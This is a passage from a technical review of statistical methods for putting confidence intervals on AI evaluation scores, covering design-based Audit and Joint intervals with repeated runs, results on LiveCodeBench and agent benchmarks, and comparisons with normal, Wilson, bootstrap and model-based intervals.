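Cheng and colleagues build such an interval for the recorded-grid score. The only randomness is in which runs the evaluator chooses from the planned table, so the guarantee holds even if a provider's fault made all the runs on one day fail together.

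Statisticians call this approach design-based inference. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) traces it to Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments in 1923 and on survey sampling in 1934. *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) notes that it sets a stricter standard than coverage averaged over an assumed population, because the interval must achieve its coverage for each fixed population. That paper deals with large samples, whereas Cheng and colleagues' guarantee holds at every sample size. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, also treat a benchmark as a finite population and look for narrow intervals under a fixed query budget.

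In the main design, the evaluator runs every item once and a random subset of items a second time. For a table of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, a budget of 1,100 runs covers one randomly chosen run on each task and a second, different run on 220 randomly chosen tasks. The evaluator chooses all 1,100 runs before seeing any results. To compute the estimate, the evaluator averages the scores within each task and then across tasks, so every task has equal weight whether it was run once or twice.

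The guarantee requires that each run's outcome not depend on which other runs the evaluator selects. This holds automatically when the results are already on file. It could fail in a live test of a hosted model if more requests slowed the server and made more runs time out.

### Estimating a score and showing that it is accurate

One run per item is enough for an unbiased estimate. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves this for an agent tested on randomly generated variants of a task, where repeats reduce the variance but do not change the expected value. If all five planned runs of each task agree, one run per task gives exactly the score that all five would give. But the evaluator can't know from one run that the others would agree, so a valid interval must allow for disagreement.

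Cheng and colleagues prove this by comparing two kinds of table. In the first, each task has a 40% chance of failing all five runs and otherwise passes all five. In the second, every task fails exactly two of its five runs. If the evaluator sees one randomly chosen run per task, each task shows an error with probability 40%, independently of the others, in both cases. The true score equals the observed average in the first kind of table. In the second, the true score is 40%, and with 880 tasks the observed average typically differs from it by about 1.7 percentage points. An interval with 95% coverage in both cases must therefore contain both the observed average and 40% at least 90% of the time.

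The gap between the two values shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of items, so no honest interval based on one run per item can shrink faster than this on every table in which all runs agree. For large suites with five planned runs, the average width of a 95% interval on the least favourable of these tables is at least 0.29/√m. At 880 items this minimum is 1.0 point, compared with 9.2 points for Hoeffding's interval, so the theorem does not rule out a much narrower interval from single runs at this size.

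Repeats improve the rate. With t repeated items, the best possible average width is proportional to

1/√(m(t + 1)),

when all runs agree within each item. If the evaluator repeats a fixed fraction of the items, the width shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so doubling the size of the suite halves it instead of reducing it by 29%. The result covers the worst case over tables with full agreement and requires at least three planned runs per item and an error probability of at most 1/12.

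The rate follows because t agreeing pairs rule out average disagreement rates above a small constant divided by t. The variance of the estimated score is proportional to the disagreement rate divided by m, so its standard deviation is at most of order 1/√(mt).

To show that no method can do better, Cheng and colleagues place a few contrary outcomes in the table. Each item has a 1/(4(t + 1)) chance of containing one planned run whose outcome differs from the rest. The repeats will probably miss all of these runs, which raise the true score on some items and lower it on others, with a net effect of order 1/√(m(t + 1)). A valid interval must be wide enough to allow for this effect, even if the evaluator uses earlier results to choose the next run.

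In theory, the evaluator can gain more by skipping some items and using those runs to repeat others. The best rate then becomes 1/√(m(t + √m)). With 880 items and a budget of 880 runs, this means skipping 29 items and repeating 29 others. In the experiments, however, this design produced wider intervals than simple random sampling for every model at the four tested budgets where it skipped items, typically by about 30%.

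### The Audit interval

The *Audit interval* turns the number of disagreements into a half-width. Suppose there are R planned runs per item and d of the t repeated items give two different results. The evaluator first calculates an upper limit U on the expected number of disagreements. It is the largest u between d and t for which

u − d + d ln(d/u) ≤ ln(2/α),

where the logarithmic term on the left is zero if d = 0. This is a Chernoff-type bound on a count.

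The next step converts U into a limit on the variance of the estimated score. Two different planned runs of an item disagree slightly more often than two independent runs with the same error rate would, because choosing one run removes it from the table. The variance of a single randomly chosen run is therefore (R − 1)/(2R) times the disagreement probability, instead of half. Averaging over m items gives the limit

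V = min{1/(4m), (R − 1)U/(2Rmt)}.

A Bernstein bound then gives the half-width

ε = cx/3 + √(2Vx + (cx/3)²),

where x = ln(4/α) and c = (R − 1)/(Rm) is the largest error that one item can contribute to the score. The method allows a 2.5% chance that U is too low and another 2.5% that the Bernstein bound fails, which gives 95% coverage in total.

For 880 items, five planned runs, 220 repeats and no disagreements, U is ln 40, or 3.69. The evaluator can therefore rule out an average disagreement rate above 3.69/220, or 1.7%. The variance limit is

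V = (4 × 3.69)/(2 × 5 × 880 × 220) = 0.0000076,

which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.28 points. With x = 4.38 and c = 0.00091, the half-width is 0.0096, or just under 1 percentage point. Hoeffding's half-width for 880 single runs is 0.046. The extra 220 runs raise the cost by a quarter and make the interval almost five times narrower.

The evaluator can also use the observed outcomes to rule out some scores. If 100 of the 4,400 planned runs are known errors, the score cannot be below 100/4,400.

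A few disagreements widen the interval considerably. The table gives half-widths in percentage points for the same design, before excluding impossible scores. The last column is for the *Joint interval*, which Cheng and colleagues use in their main experiment.

| Disagreements in 220 pairs | Upper limit U | Audit | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 13.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 21.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
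| 20 | 34.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 59.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

### The Joint interval

Audit bounds the disagreement rate and the error in the score separately, and pays for each with part of the 5%. Joint puts both into a single exponential bound. For suitable values of u, Cheng and colleagues find a penalty ψ(u) such that

E[exp(um(q − θ) − ψ(u)d)] ≤ 1

for every table, where q is the estimated score and θ the true one. The proof averages over the random choice of repeated items. Without the penalty, the exponential's expected value could exceed 1 on tables with many mixed items. Those tables also tend to produce many disagreements, and each disagreement reduces the exponential.

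Markov's inequality then limits the chance of a large error for each value of d. The best u depends on how many disagreements occur, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance, so Joint uses a weighted average over several values of u. The half-width grows with d. With no repeats, Joint gives Hoeffding's interval. If every item has two runs, Joint becomes the *Pair interval*, which uses the fact that two runs average 0 or 1 if they agree and ½ if they disagree.

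Honest intervals can be narrower than Joint. In 19 small cases, Cheng and colleagues searched by computer for the interval rule with the smallest worst-case average width on tables with full agreement. Joint was 12% to 82% wider than the best rule.

### Results on LiveCodeBench

To test the method, Cheng and colleagues used recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, for 16 model configurations. Each configuration had at least five results on each of 880 tasks, and they treated the average of the first five as the true score. They then drew runs at random from these results 1,000 times for each configuration and budget.

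The comparison method, uniform sampling, picks the same number of runs at random from all 4,400, regardless of task. Its interval is much narrower than Hoeffding's because it uses the exact distribution of the number of successes in such a sample.

| Repeated tasks | Total runs | Joint's width relative to uniform sampling (median) | Configurations where Joint was narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | 1.56 | 0 of 16 |
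| 15 | 895 | 0.97 | 9 of 16 |
| 88 | 968 | 0.81 | 14 of 16 |
| 220 | 1,100 | 0.69 | 15 of 16 |
| 440 | 1,320 | 0.67 | 14 of 16 |
| 880 | 1,760 | 0.68 | 14 of 16 |

With 1,100 runs, Joint's intervals were narrower for 15 of the 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. To reach an average width of 4 points, the median configuration needed 1,100 runs with Joint and 1,760 with uniform sampling.

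The estimate improved more than the interval did. At 1,100 runs, its mean squared error was 87% lower than with uniform sampling, so its typical error was about 64% smaller. Most of this improvement comes from covering every task, since uniform sampling misses some tasks and picks others several times. Joint's interval can't shrink as much because it must also be valid for less favourable tables. Its coverage was between 99.2% and 100% at every budget, although the target was 95%.

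The disagreement count accounts for most of the narrowing. Cheng and colleagues also calculated an interval from the same estimates without the count. At 1,100 runs, the Joint interval was less than half as wide as this one for the median configuration, and even with eight repeated tasks it was 27% narrower.

The gain varied by model. Joint's interval was 47% narrower than uniform sampling's for Gemini 1.5 Flash but 5% wider for DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview. The three configurations with the smallest gains were all early reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Most of the other models answered without a long reasoning phase, so the median of 30.6% may overstate the gain for current models.

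Cheng and colleagues fixed the designs, budgets and random seeds before looking at which answers were correct. In their plan, they emphasised the design that skips tasks, which did worse than uniform sampling, but they also specified the comparison in which Joint did better than uniform sampling.

### Results on agents and long runs

The method did much worse on agents. Cheng and colleagues used Bjarnason and colleagues' SWE-Bench-Verified results, which include ten attempts per task for each of 12 configurations. They grouped each task's attempts into five pairs and counted each pair as one planned run. The run ended at the first success in one analysis and at the first failure in the other. The 12 configurations, two stopping rules and six budgets gave 144 conditions. Joint gave a narrower interval than uniform sampling in only 6 of them, and Audit in none. When every task had two runs,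 Pair gave a narrower interval in 1 of 24 conditions.

Agents' results are less consistent than those of the LiveCodeBench models. Two of the agents had mixed outcomes on about 37% and 27% of tasks across five single attempts. The median for the LiveCodeBench models was 11%, with a range from 4% to 28%.

The third test used responses from a collection that Brown and colleagues published in 2024. Each run had up to 1,000 responses to the same problem and again ended at the first success or the first failure. Joint was narrower than uniform sampling in 27 of 528 conditions, and its median width was 1.5 times as large. Twenty of the 27 came from the first-success analysis of two configurations on one mathematics benchmark. Small suites are a likely reason Joint did worse in many of the other conditions, since the eight sets that Ye uses from the same collection have only 127 or 128 problems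 each.

Long runs also raise the question of whether stopping early could pay for more observations. In the worst case, it can't. If every run reaches its decisive success or failure only at the last step, an evaluator with a fixed budget learns nothing from an incomplete run. For a table of N runs and a budget that covers n complete ones, Cheng and colleagues prove that the worst-case mean squared error of any estimate is at least

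(N − n)(N + 2)/(6N²(n + 2)).

With 1,100 of 4,400 runs, the square root of this limit is 1.1 points. Uniform sampling has a worst-case error of 1.3 points, so no other way of choosing runs could do much better without further information about the table.

Cheng and colleagues designed the agent and long-run analyses after seeing the outcomes, but the losses are so consistent that the timing is unlikely to explain them.

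### When disagreements narrow the interval

The alternative to Joint is uniform sampling, whose interval width depends mostly on the score. With 1,100 of 4,400 runs, uniform sampling gives a half-width of about 2.6 points when the score is near 50%. By the Joint formula, repeated runs give a narrower interval if fewer than about 30 of the 220 pairs (13%) disagree. On a mixed item with five planned runs, 40% to 60% of pairs disagree, so the 13% threshold corresponds to roughly a quarter of the items having mixed outcomes.

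The method is much less useful at the low error rates common in safety testing. At an error rate of 5%, uniform sampling's half-width is about 1.2 points, and Joint matches it only if no more than about two of the 220 pairs disagree. If errors clustered as strongly as in the 100-item example suite, about six pairs would disagree on average, and uniform sampling would give the narrower interval.

Cheng and colleagues make this comparison exact by calculating, for each score and budget, a disagreement rate below which Joint is guaranteed to be at least as narrow on average as uniform sampling. The LiveCodeBench tables met this condition in 73 of the 112 combinations of configuration and budget in which some but not all tasks had repeats. Joint was narrower in all 73 and in five others. Checking the condition requires the complete table, so an evaluator who plans with it needs a good guess of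 the score and disagreement rate from an earlier model or a pilot.

The width of Audit's interval relative to uniform sampling's also depends on the number of items. In constructed tables with a score of 50%, full agreement and about 10% of items repeated, Audit's interval was 31% wider with 128 items and 34% narrower with 512. With few items there are few pairs, so even perfect agreement cannot rule out a fairly high disagreement rate.

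Suppose the evaluator planned five runs on each of the example suite's 100 items but made only two on each. Four items fail twice, two give mixed results and the other 94 pass twice, for 10 errors in 200 runs. The Pair interval is 5% ± 4.2 points, or 2.0% to 9.2% after excluding impossible scores. If the evaluator had drawn 200 of the 500 planned runs uniformly and found 10 errors, the exact interval would be narrower, at about 3% to 8%.

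An interval can have nonzero width even when repeated runs agree completely. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which evaluates language models on a sample of a larger data set, reports such intervals for groups whose observed predictions are all the same. Like those of Cheng and colleagues, these intervals rely on the random choice of what to observe. They describe the average of five recorded runs and do not include uncertainty about future runs.

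### From the planned runs to the fixed-list error rate

An evaluator usually wants to know how often the system would fail on further runs of the same items, not only on the planned ones. This requires a new assumption: all runs must be independent, and runs on the same item must share an error probability. The recorded-grid score is then itself an average of mR independent outcomes. By Hoeffding's bound, it lies within

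√(ln(2/β)/(2mR))

of the fixed-list error rate with probability at least 1 − β. Cheng and colleagues add this allowance to both ends of the interval, which lowers the guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to 1 − α − β.

For the design with 880 items and five planned runs, splitting the 5% equally gives an allowance of 2.2 points. Audit's half-width without disagreements rises from 1.0 to 1.1 points because it now uses α = 0.025. The total is 3.4 points, most of which comes from the allowance.

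The evaluator can avoid nearly all of this allowance by imagining a longer plan. If runs are independent and identically distributed on each item, the runs made are equivalent to a random selection from any larger number of planned runs. With a million planned runs per item, the allowance is less than 0.01 points, while the factor (R − 1)/R in the Audit formula rises only from 0.8 to almost 1. After 220 agreeing pairs, the total half-width for the fixed-list error rate is about 1.1 points. A single sweep of 880 items with a 50% error rate would give a Clopper–Pearson half-width of 3.4 points.

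This advantage again depends on having many items. For the 100-item suite with two runs each and two disagreements, Audit gives 5% ± 6.0 points for the fixed-list error rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval from the same 200 runs is narrower, at 2.4% to 9.0%.

Ye uses repeated runs to answer questions such as what share of the items a model solves at least half the time. Ye counts how many items had each number of successes, then considers which mixes of success probabilities could have produced those counts. Each candidate mix implies its own variance for the counts, so the method doesn't need a separate variance estimate. Ye then computes the smallest and largest shares among the mixes that fit, which are the ends of the interval. Like Hoeffding's interval, it has at least its stated coverage for a fixed list of items at any sample size if the runs are independent.

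The gain grows with the number of runs per item. Across simulated suites, Ye's intervals for a measure of how many items the model can ever solve were a median of 18% narrower than the best alternative of the same general type with 32 runs per item, 39% with 128 and 56% with 512. They were also very cautious, since the constraints excluded the true mix in at most 0.2% of simulations, although the method allows 5%. Ye's simulations used at least 32 runs per item, so they provide little evidence about suites with two or three.

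## Comparison with normal, bootstrap and model-based intervals

Few evaluators use any of the bounds described so far. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Evaluators who report uncertainty mostly use the normal approximation, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes. The main alternatives are the Wilson interval, the bootstrap and Bayesian models. All of these methods give much narrower intervals than Hoeffding's bound, but none guarantees its stated coverage for every system and every sample size.

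### Normal and Wilson intervals

The normal interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent observations has an approximately normal distribution. The choice of standard error determines which error rate the interval describes, so the example suite gives three different intervals.

| Standard error | Target | 95% normal interval |
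|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points, treating all 300 runs as equally likely to fail | fixed-list error rate | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| 0.7 points, from disagreements between runs | fixed-list error rate | 3.7% to 6.3% |
| 2.0 points, from the 100 item means | population error rate | 1.1% to 8.9% |

The normal approximation fails at low error rates because the standard error is also estimated from the sample. A sample with few errors gives a low error rate and a small standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is too low. With 100 independent runs and a true error rate of 5%, the normal interval contains the true rate only 87.7% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from samples with two errors or fewer.

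Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate rate p would imply. It keeps every p for which the observed rate q is within z√(p(1 − p)/n) of p, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving this quadratic gives the endpoints

(q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²)))/(1 + z²/n).

For 15 errors in 300 runs, the Wilson interval is 3.1% to 8.1%. For no errors in 300 runs, the Wilson interval is 0% to 1.3%, whereas the normal interval shrinks to the single point 0%. For the population error rate, the evaluator can replace n with the equivalent number of independent runs, which is about 123 in the 15-error example and widens the Wilson interval to 2.3% to 10.4%.

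Wilson's interval is still an approximation, and its coverage can fall well below 95%. After one error in 300 runs, its lower end is 0.059%. If the system's true error rate is just below that, at about one failure in 1,700 runs, 16% of 300-run tests will contain at least one error, and their intervals will all lie entirely above the true rate. Coverage is then 84%. These misses make the system look worse than it is, so they matter less in safety testing than an upper limit that is too low.

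### Coverage on small simulated suites

Bowyer and colleagues tested these intervals on small simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 benchmarks at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and its coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks. The bootstrap interval's coverage was also below its nominal level. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to theirs.

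The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing the evaluator's beliefs about the error rate before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. After x errors in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and its middle 95% is the *credible interval*. For 15 errors in 300 runs, this is 3.1% to 8.1%, the same as Wilson's interval to one decimal place.

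They prefer both methods to the Clopper–Pearson interval, which they consider too wide in practice because its coverage usually exceeds the stated level. The difference is considerable after three error-free runs of one item, when Wilson's upper limit is 0.56 and Clopper–Pearson's is 0.71. For the 300 pooled runs in the example, however, the Clopper–Pearson interval is only about 5% wider than Wilson's, which is worth accepting for guaranteed coverage.

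The coverage figures in this experiment are averages over the simulated success rates. This is a weaker standard than honesty, which requires the nominal coverage at every success rate. When success rates are drawn uniformly, only 1% of them correspond to an error rate below 1%, so a method could fail on nearly all such systems and still have good average coverage. The normal interval averages 92.5% coverage, for example, but has only 63% coverage at an error rate of 1%.

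The Bayesian interval could not have failed the main test, because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform prior that the interval assumes. When the true rate comes from the prior, a 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing it given any data set, and therefore also on average over data sets. The checks with other distributions are more informative. When the true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small benchmarks, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Bowyer and colleagues also found similar results with the success rate fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, but they did not test the 99% or 99.9% rates that safety tests often require.

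The credible interval has zero coverage when the true failure rate is zero. A system that never fails always produces 300 clean runs out of 300, and the interval then extends from 0.008% to 1.2%, which excludes the true rate. An error of 0.008 percentage points would hardly matter to an evaluator, but it shows that coverage at a particular true rate can be far below the average coverage.

A second experiment simulated groups of related questions. Neither the ordinary normal interval nor one with clustered standard errors had the right coverage on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups did well at every size. Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from this model, in which the groups' success rates follow a beta distribution. Their further checks changed the system's overall success rate but kept the beta distribution. The experiment therefore shows only that the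 model works when its assumption about difficulty is correct.

### The bootstrap with few runs per item

The bootstrap treats the observed data as the population. It draws thousands of new data sets from the original, with replacement, and calculates the error rate in each. The middle 95% of these rates is the percentile bootstrap interval. This method doesn't assume a formula for the scores, but the new data sets can contain only values that occurred in the original. If the original has no errors, every new data set also has none, and the interval is again the single point 0.

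In the example suite, a bootstrap that resamples whole items gives an interval of about 1.7% to 9.3% for the population error rate. Resampling only the runs within each item gives 4.0% to 6.0% for the fixed-list error rate. This second interval is too narrow because an item's three observed runs vary less around their own average than around the item's true error probability. On average, resampling only runs understates the variance by a third with three runs per item and by half with two.

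*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* measures how the choice of what to resample affects interval coverage for agents that operate mobile apps. Its simulation has many task templates (scenarios), variations of each template (configurations) and repeated runs. Resampling only the runs gave 17% coverage for the average over the suite. Also resampling the configurations raised coverage to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%. Low coverage is expected when only the runs are resampled, because that method suits only a fixed list of tasks.

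The same paper varies the number of runs per configuration. With three runs, the normal interval for a single configuration's success probability had 25% coverage, while Wilson's had about 95% for any number of runs. When all three runs agree, the normal interval has zero width and always misses the true probability, which is never exactly 0 or 1 under the beta distribution that the paper assumes. Under that distribution, all three runs agree about 72% of the time, far less often than in the real data.

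The 25% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If the configurations always succeed or always fail, the zero-width interval is correct. But the normal interval is a poor choice for an item with mixed results, because its coverage with three runs is about 48% at an error probability of 0.2. The 95% figure for Wilson's interval is also an average, and the interval's coverage with three runs falls to 83% for some error probabilities.

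*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tests a similar structure, with about three texts per person corresponding to three runs per item. An ordinary bootstrap that ignored the grouping had average coverage of about 92%, while Wilson intervals that corrected for the grouping and the limited number of people had about 95%. With only 20 people, resampling whole people gave 91.7% coverage, and resampling people and then their texts gave 94.7%. The second method counts the variation between texts twice, because each person's average already includes it. This widens the intervals, which helps offset the bootstrap's tendency to make them too narrow when there are so few people.

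The bootstrap can also be centred on the wrong value. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of items fail at least half the time. An item with an error probability of 0.4 fails at least two of three runs 35% of the time, and is then wrongly counted in that share. Resampling the same item means does not correct the mistake. Ye tested a bootstrap that substitutes observed rates for the true ones and found coverage below the stated level in 41 of 135 simulated settings. All the intervals with finite-sample guarantees contained the true value in every simulation.

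### Tests based on real scores

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, based their simulations on results from real models. They used 12 classification tasks and 12 segmentation tasks (outlining an organ or tumour), with 19 models for each type of task. For each of the 456 combinations of task and model, they fitted a smooth distribution to the observed results without assuming a standard formula. They treated this distribution as the truth, drew 10,000 test sets from it at each of several sizes, and counted how often each interval method captured the true value.

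For classification accuracy with ten cases, Wilson's interval had median coverage close to 95%. The percentile bootstrap had 91%, and a bootstrap that corrects for bias and skewness had 88%. The differences became unimportant above about 25 cases. The normal interval performed poorly, and Clopper–Pearson's coverage was consistently above 95%.

For average segmentation scores, Hoeffding's interval was typically more than three times as wide as Student's t interval, which is the normal interval with a small correction for estimating the variance. For the least variable quarter of the combinations, it was at least seven times as wide. In the example suite, the ratio is a typical 3.5, with half-widths for the population error rate of 13.6 points for Hoeffding's interval and 3.9 points for the normal interval.

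The empirical Bernstein interval was even wider than Hoeffding's until the test set reached about 200 cases. At 2,000 cases it was still more than twice as wide as the t interval. As the sample grows, that ratio approaches 1.51, because the empirical Bernstein formula uses √(2 ln 80) = 2.96 standard errors instead of 1.96.

André and colleagues conclude that the percentile bootstrap is the most robust method across the many performance measures they studied. Arawjo, who simulated AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items, strongly advises against bootstrap intervals at that size and recommends Wilson's interval for pass-or-fail scores. The two used different tests. Arawjo deliberately included difficult cases, such as scores that are almost all zero, and reports both the average and worst coverage of each method. Errors are rare in safety tests, so most scores are zero and Arawjo's warning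 is more relevant. Arawjo's software also offers versions of Wilson's interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves their validation to later work.

### What a noise model adds

The beta-binomial model is a common parametric noise model. It assumes that each item's error probability is drawn from a beta distribution and that runs on the same item are independent given that probability. The evaluator estimates the distribution's mean and spread from the whole suite.

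Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian model for grouped questions has this form, with each item as a group and its runs as the questions. They give the mean a uniform prior. The spread depends on a parameter d, which has an exponential prior with mean 1, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d). For the example suite, the model gives an interval of about 2.3% to 10.0% for the population error rate. This is only slightly narrower than the Wilson interval of 2.3% to 10.4% or Gaffke's guaranteed interval of 1.9% to 10.8%.

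The model gives much narrower intervals for individual items. Under a fitted beta distribution with a mean of 5% and an intraclass correlation of 0.72, an item that passed all three runs has an estimated error probability of 0.6%, with a 95% interval that extends only to about 6%, compared with 71% for Clopper–Pearson. Each item's estimate also uses data from the other items, which statisticians call borrowing strength. Since 93 of the 100 items never failed, the fitted distribution implies that most items have very low error probabilities, and that an item with three clean runs is probably one of them.

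A model can also use results from other systems to improve the estimate for each one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends generalised linear mixed models for this. Such a model typically describes the log-odds of a correct answer as the sum of the system's ability and the item's easiness, and assumes that easiness is normally distributed across items. If most systems fail an item, its estimated easiness is low, and the model uses that estimate when assessing the next system.

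The report applies this approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks. For performance on new questions, it finds that simple averages give valid but wide intervals. It also finds that more runs per item narrow these intervals and that the mixed model narrows them further. When the mixed model is well specified, its estimates of average performance are similar to the simple averages.

The statistical model also provides information that an interval for the average cannot. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, but their answers to any one question were more consistent on the first task, which asks about small tables, than on the second, which asks whether arguments are valid. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, a question's estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned.

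Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, make more use of other systems' results. They ran six known models ten times on each question, then used as few as 20 questions to estimate where a new model ranks among them. Their method gives a probability for each rank rather than an interval for an error rate.

### What three runs cannot check

These gains depend on the assumed distribution of difficulty. As Ye explains, n runs per item can identify only the first n moments of that distribution, which are the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ. With two runs, each item has 0, 1 or 2 errors, and the proportions of items with each count sum to 1, so only two of them are independent. The beta-binomial model has two parameters and can match these proportions exactly whenever runs on the same item are positively correlated, so a perfect fit is not evidence for the model.

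Three runs leave only one proportion to check. The table compares the example suite under three assumptions about difficulty, each of which gives an average error rate of 5%.

| Assumption | Expected items with 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors | Items expected to fail at least once in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution | 92.9, 2.3, 1.7, 3.1 | 13 |
| 3 items always fail, 4 fail half the time, 93 never fail | 93.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 | 7 |
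| 3 always fail, 2 fail two-thirds of the time, 95 fail 0.7% of the time | 93.1, 2.4, 0.9, 3.6 | 53 |

All three assumptions fit the observed counts of 93, 2, 2 and 3 well, but they give different estimates of how many items would fail at least once if users attempted each one 100 times. A company that relied on the beta distribution would expect 13 such items when the true number could be 53. Testing more items would help only if there were enough to detect small differences in the counts, and some distributions have the same first three moments and could not be told apart with any number of items. Ye likewise argues that the narrow intervals in published forecasts of how often a system will succeed in many attempts depend on the assumed distribution.

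Evidence that standard distributions fit real evaluation results is mixed. André and colleagues tested the segmentation scores against 11 common families, including the normal, beta and gamma distributions, and found none adequate, except perhaps the log-normal for two distance measures. Their scores describe individual images, not the difficulty of repeated pass-or-fail tasks, so the result does not rule out a beta distribution for agents. Zhou and colleagues fitted beta distributions to repeated coding results. They warn that the fit is sensitive when both shape parameters are far below 1, which happens when most items nearly always pass or nearly always fail. The example suite's fitted parameters, about 0.02 and 0.37, are in this range.

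An incorrect distribution does less harm to estimates of the average error rate. If every item gets the same number of runs, the standard error depends only on the average and the intraclass correlation, and two runs per item are enough to estimate both. In a large suite, a beta-binomial model can therefore give a reasonable interval for the average even when the true distribution has a different shape. NIST notes that mixed models rely on more assumptions than simple averages but provide some ways to check them. Those checks are more useful with many systems and runs than with one system and three runs.

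### Width and decisions

The guaranteed and approximate methods lead to different conclusions about the example suite if the evaluator wants the population error rate to be below 10%.

| Method | 95% interval for the population error rate | Basis for the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, from item means | 1.1% to 8.9% | large number of items |
| Bootstrap, resampling items | 1.7% to 9.3% | large number of items |
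| Beta-binomial with Bayesian priors | 2.3% to 10.0% | correct model and priors, on average |
| Wilson, with 123 equivalent runs | 2.3% to 10.4% | approximation |
| Gaffke | 1.9% to 10.8% | guaranteed for independent items |
| Relative entropy | 1.1% to 13.2% | guaranteed for independent items |
| Hoeffding | 0% to 18.6% | guaranteed for independent items |

Suppose that runs on the same item always agree, and that an evaluator tests 100 randomly chosen items and approves a system only if the whole 95% interval for its error rate lies below 10%. The normal and bootstrap intervals support approval, but the intervals with guaranteed coverage do not rule out an error rate of 10% or more.

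| Method | Chance of approval at a true error rate of 5% | Chance of approval at a true error rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62% | 5.8% |
| Wilson or Clopper–Pearson | 44% | 2.4% |
| Relative entropy | 12% | 0.2% |
| Hoeffding | 0% | 0% |

A two-sided 95% interval should allow at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly approving a system with a 10% error rate. The normal interval allows more than twice that. No system can pass after 100 items with Hoeffding's interval, because even a perfect result leaves an upper limit of 13.6%. An evaluator who used only Hoeffding's interval would reject or keep testing systems that are good enough, and might eventually start ignoring the intervals. In this case, Clopper–Pearson keeps the 2.5% guarantee, and systems pass exactly as often as they do with Wilson's approximation.

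For more complicated targets, a guarantee can still require a much wider interval. Ye compares a guaranteed interval with one that is valid only in large samples, for a measure close to the share of a population's tasks that a model can ever solve. Neither interval assumes a formula for difficulty. With 1,000 items and 32 runs per item, the guaranteed interval was about twice as wide.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* estimates the harm from intervals that are too narrow. It considers someone who chooses between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro for each of 15 apps, and switches to whichever model an interval shows to be better. The expected loss for each app is the chance of picking the worse model multiplied by the difference in success rates. The total was 9.8% with normal intervals and 6.0% with the full bootstrap, which showed no clear winner on three apps where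 the normal intervals showed one. However, this calculation counts no loss for apps without a clear winner. Someone who has to deploy one of the two models must still choose for those apps, and may do no better by declaring the result uncertain.

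## Comparing systems and planning the number of runs

Choosing between two systems requires an interval for the difference between their error rates. Requiring that their separate intervals not overlap is too strict. With 300 runs per system, Hoeffding's two intervals overlap unless the observed rates differ by more than 15.7 percentage points, but an interval for the difference has a half-width of 11.1 points.

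### Differences on a fixed list

Suppose systems A and B each make N independent runs on the same fixed list, with equal numbers of runs on every item. The observed difference q_A − q_B is a sum of 2N independent terms, each with a range of 1/N. The squared ranges add up to 2/N, so the version of Hoeffding's bound for unequal ranges gives the half-width

√(ln(2/α)/N).

Let A be the system from the example suite, with 15 errors in 300 runs, and let B make 6 errors on the same 100 items. Errors occurred on only seven items.

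| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by A in three runs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors by B in three runs | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hoeffding's 95% interval for the difference is 3 ± 11.1 points, which does not show which system is better. Combining two Clopper–Pearson intervals gives a narrower interval that still has guaranteed coverage. The evaluator computes each at 97.5% confidence, so the chance that either one misses the true error rate is at most 5%. The intervals are 2.6% to 8.6% for A and 0.6% to 4.7% for B, so the difference lies between −2.1 and 8.0 points. A normal interval based on disagreements between runs is 1.4 to 4.6 points and would indicate that B is better, but its coverage is not guaranteed and it relies on very few disagreements.

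### Why pairing does not help Hoeffding's bound

For the population error rates, the evaluator takes the difference between the two systems' means on each item. These m differences are independent if the items are, and each lies between −1 and 1. The range is now 2, so the half-width is

√(2 ln(2/α)/m),

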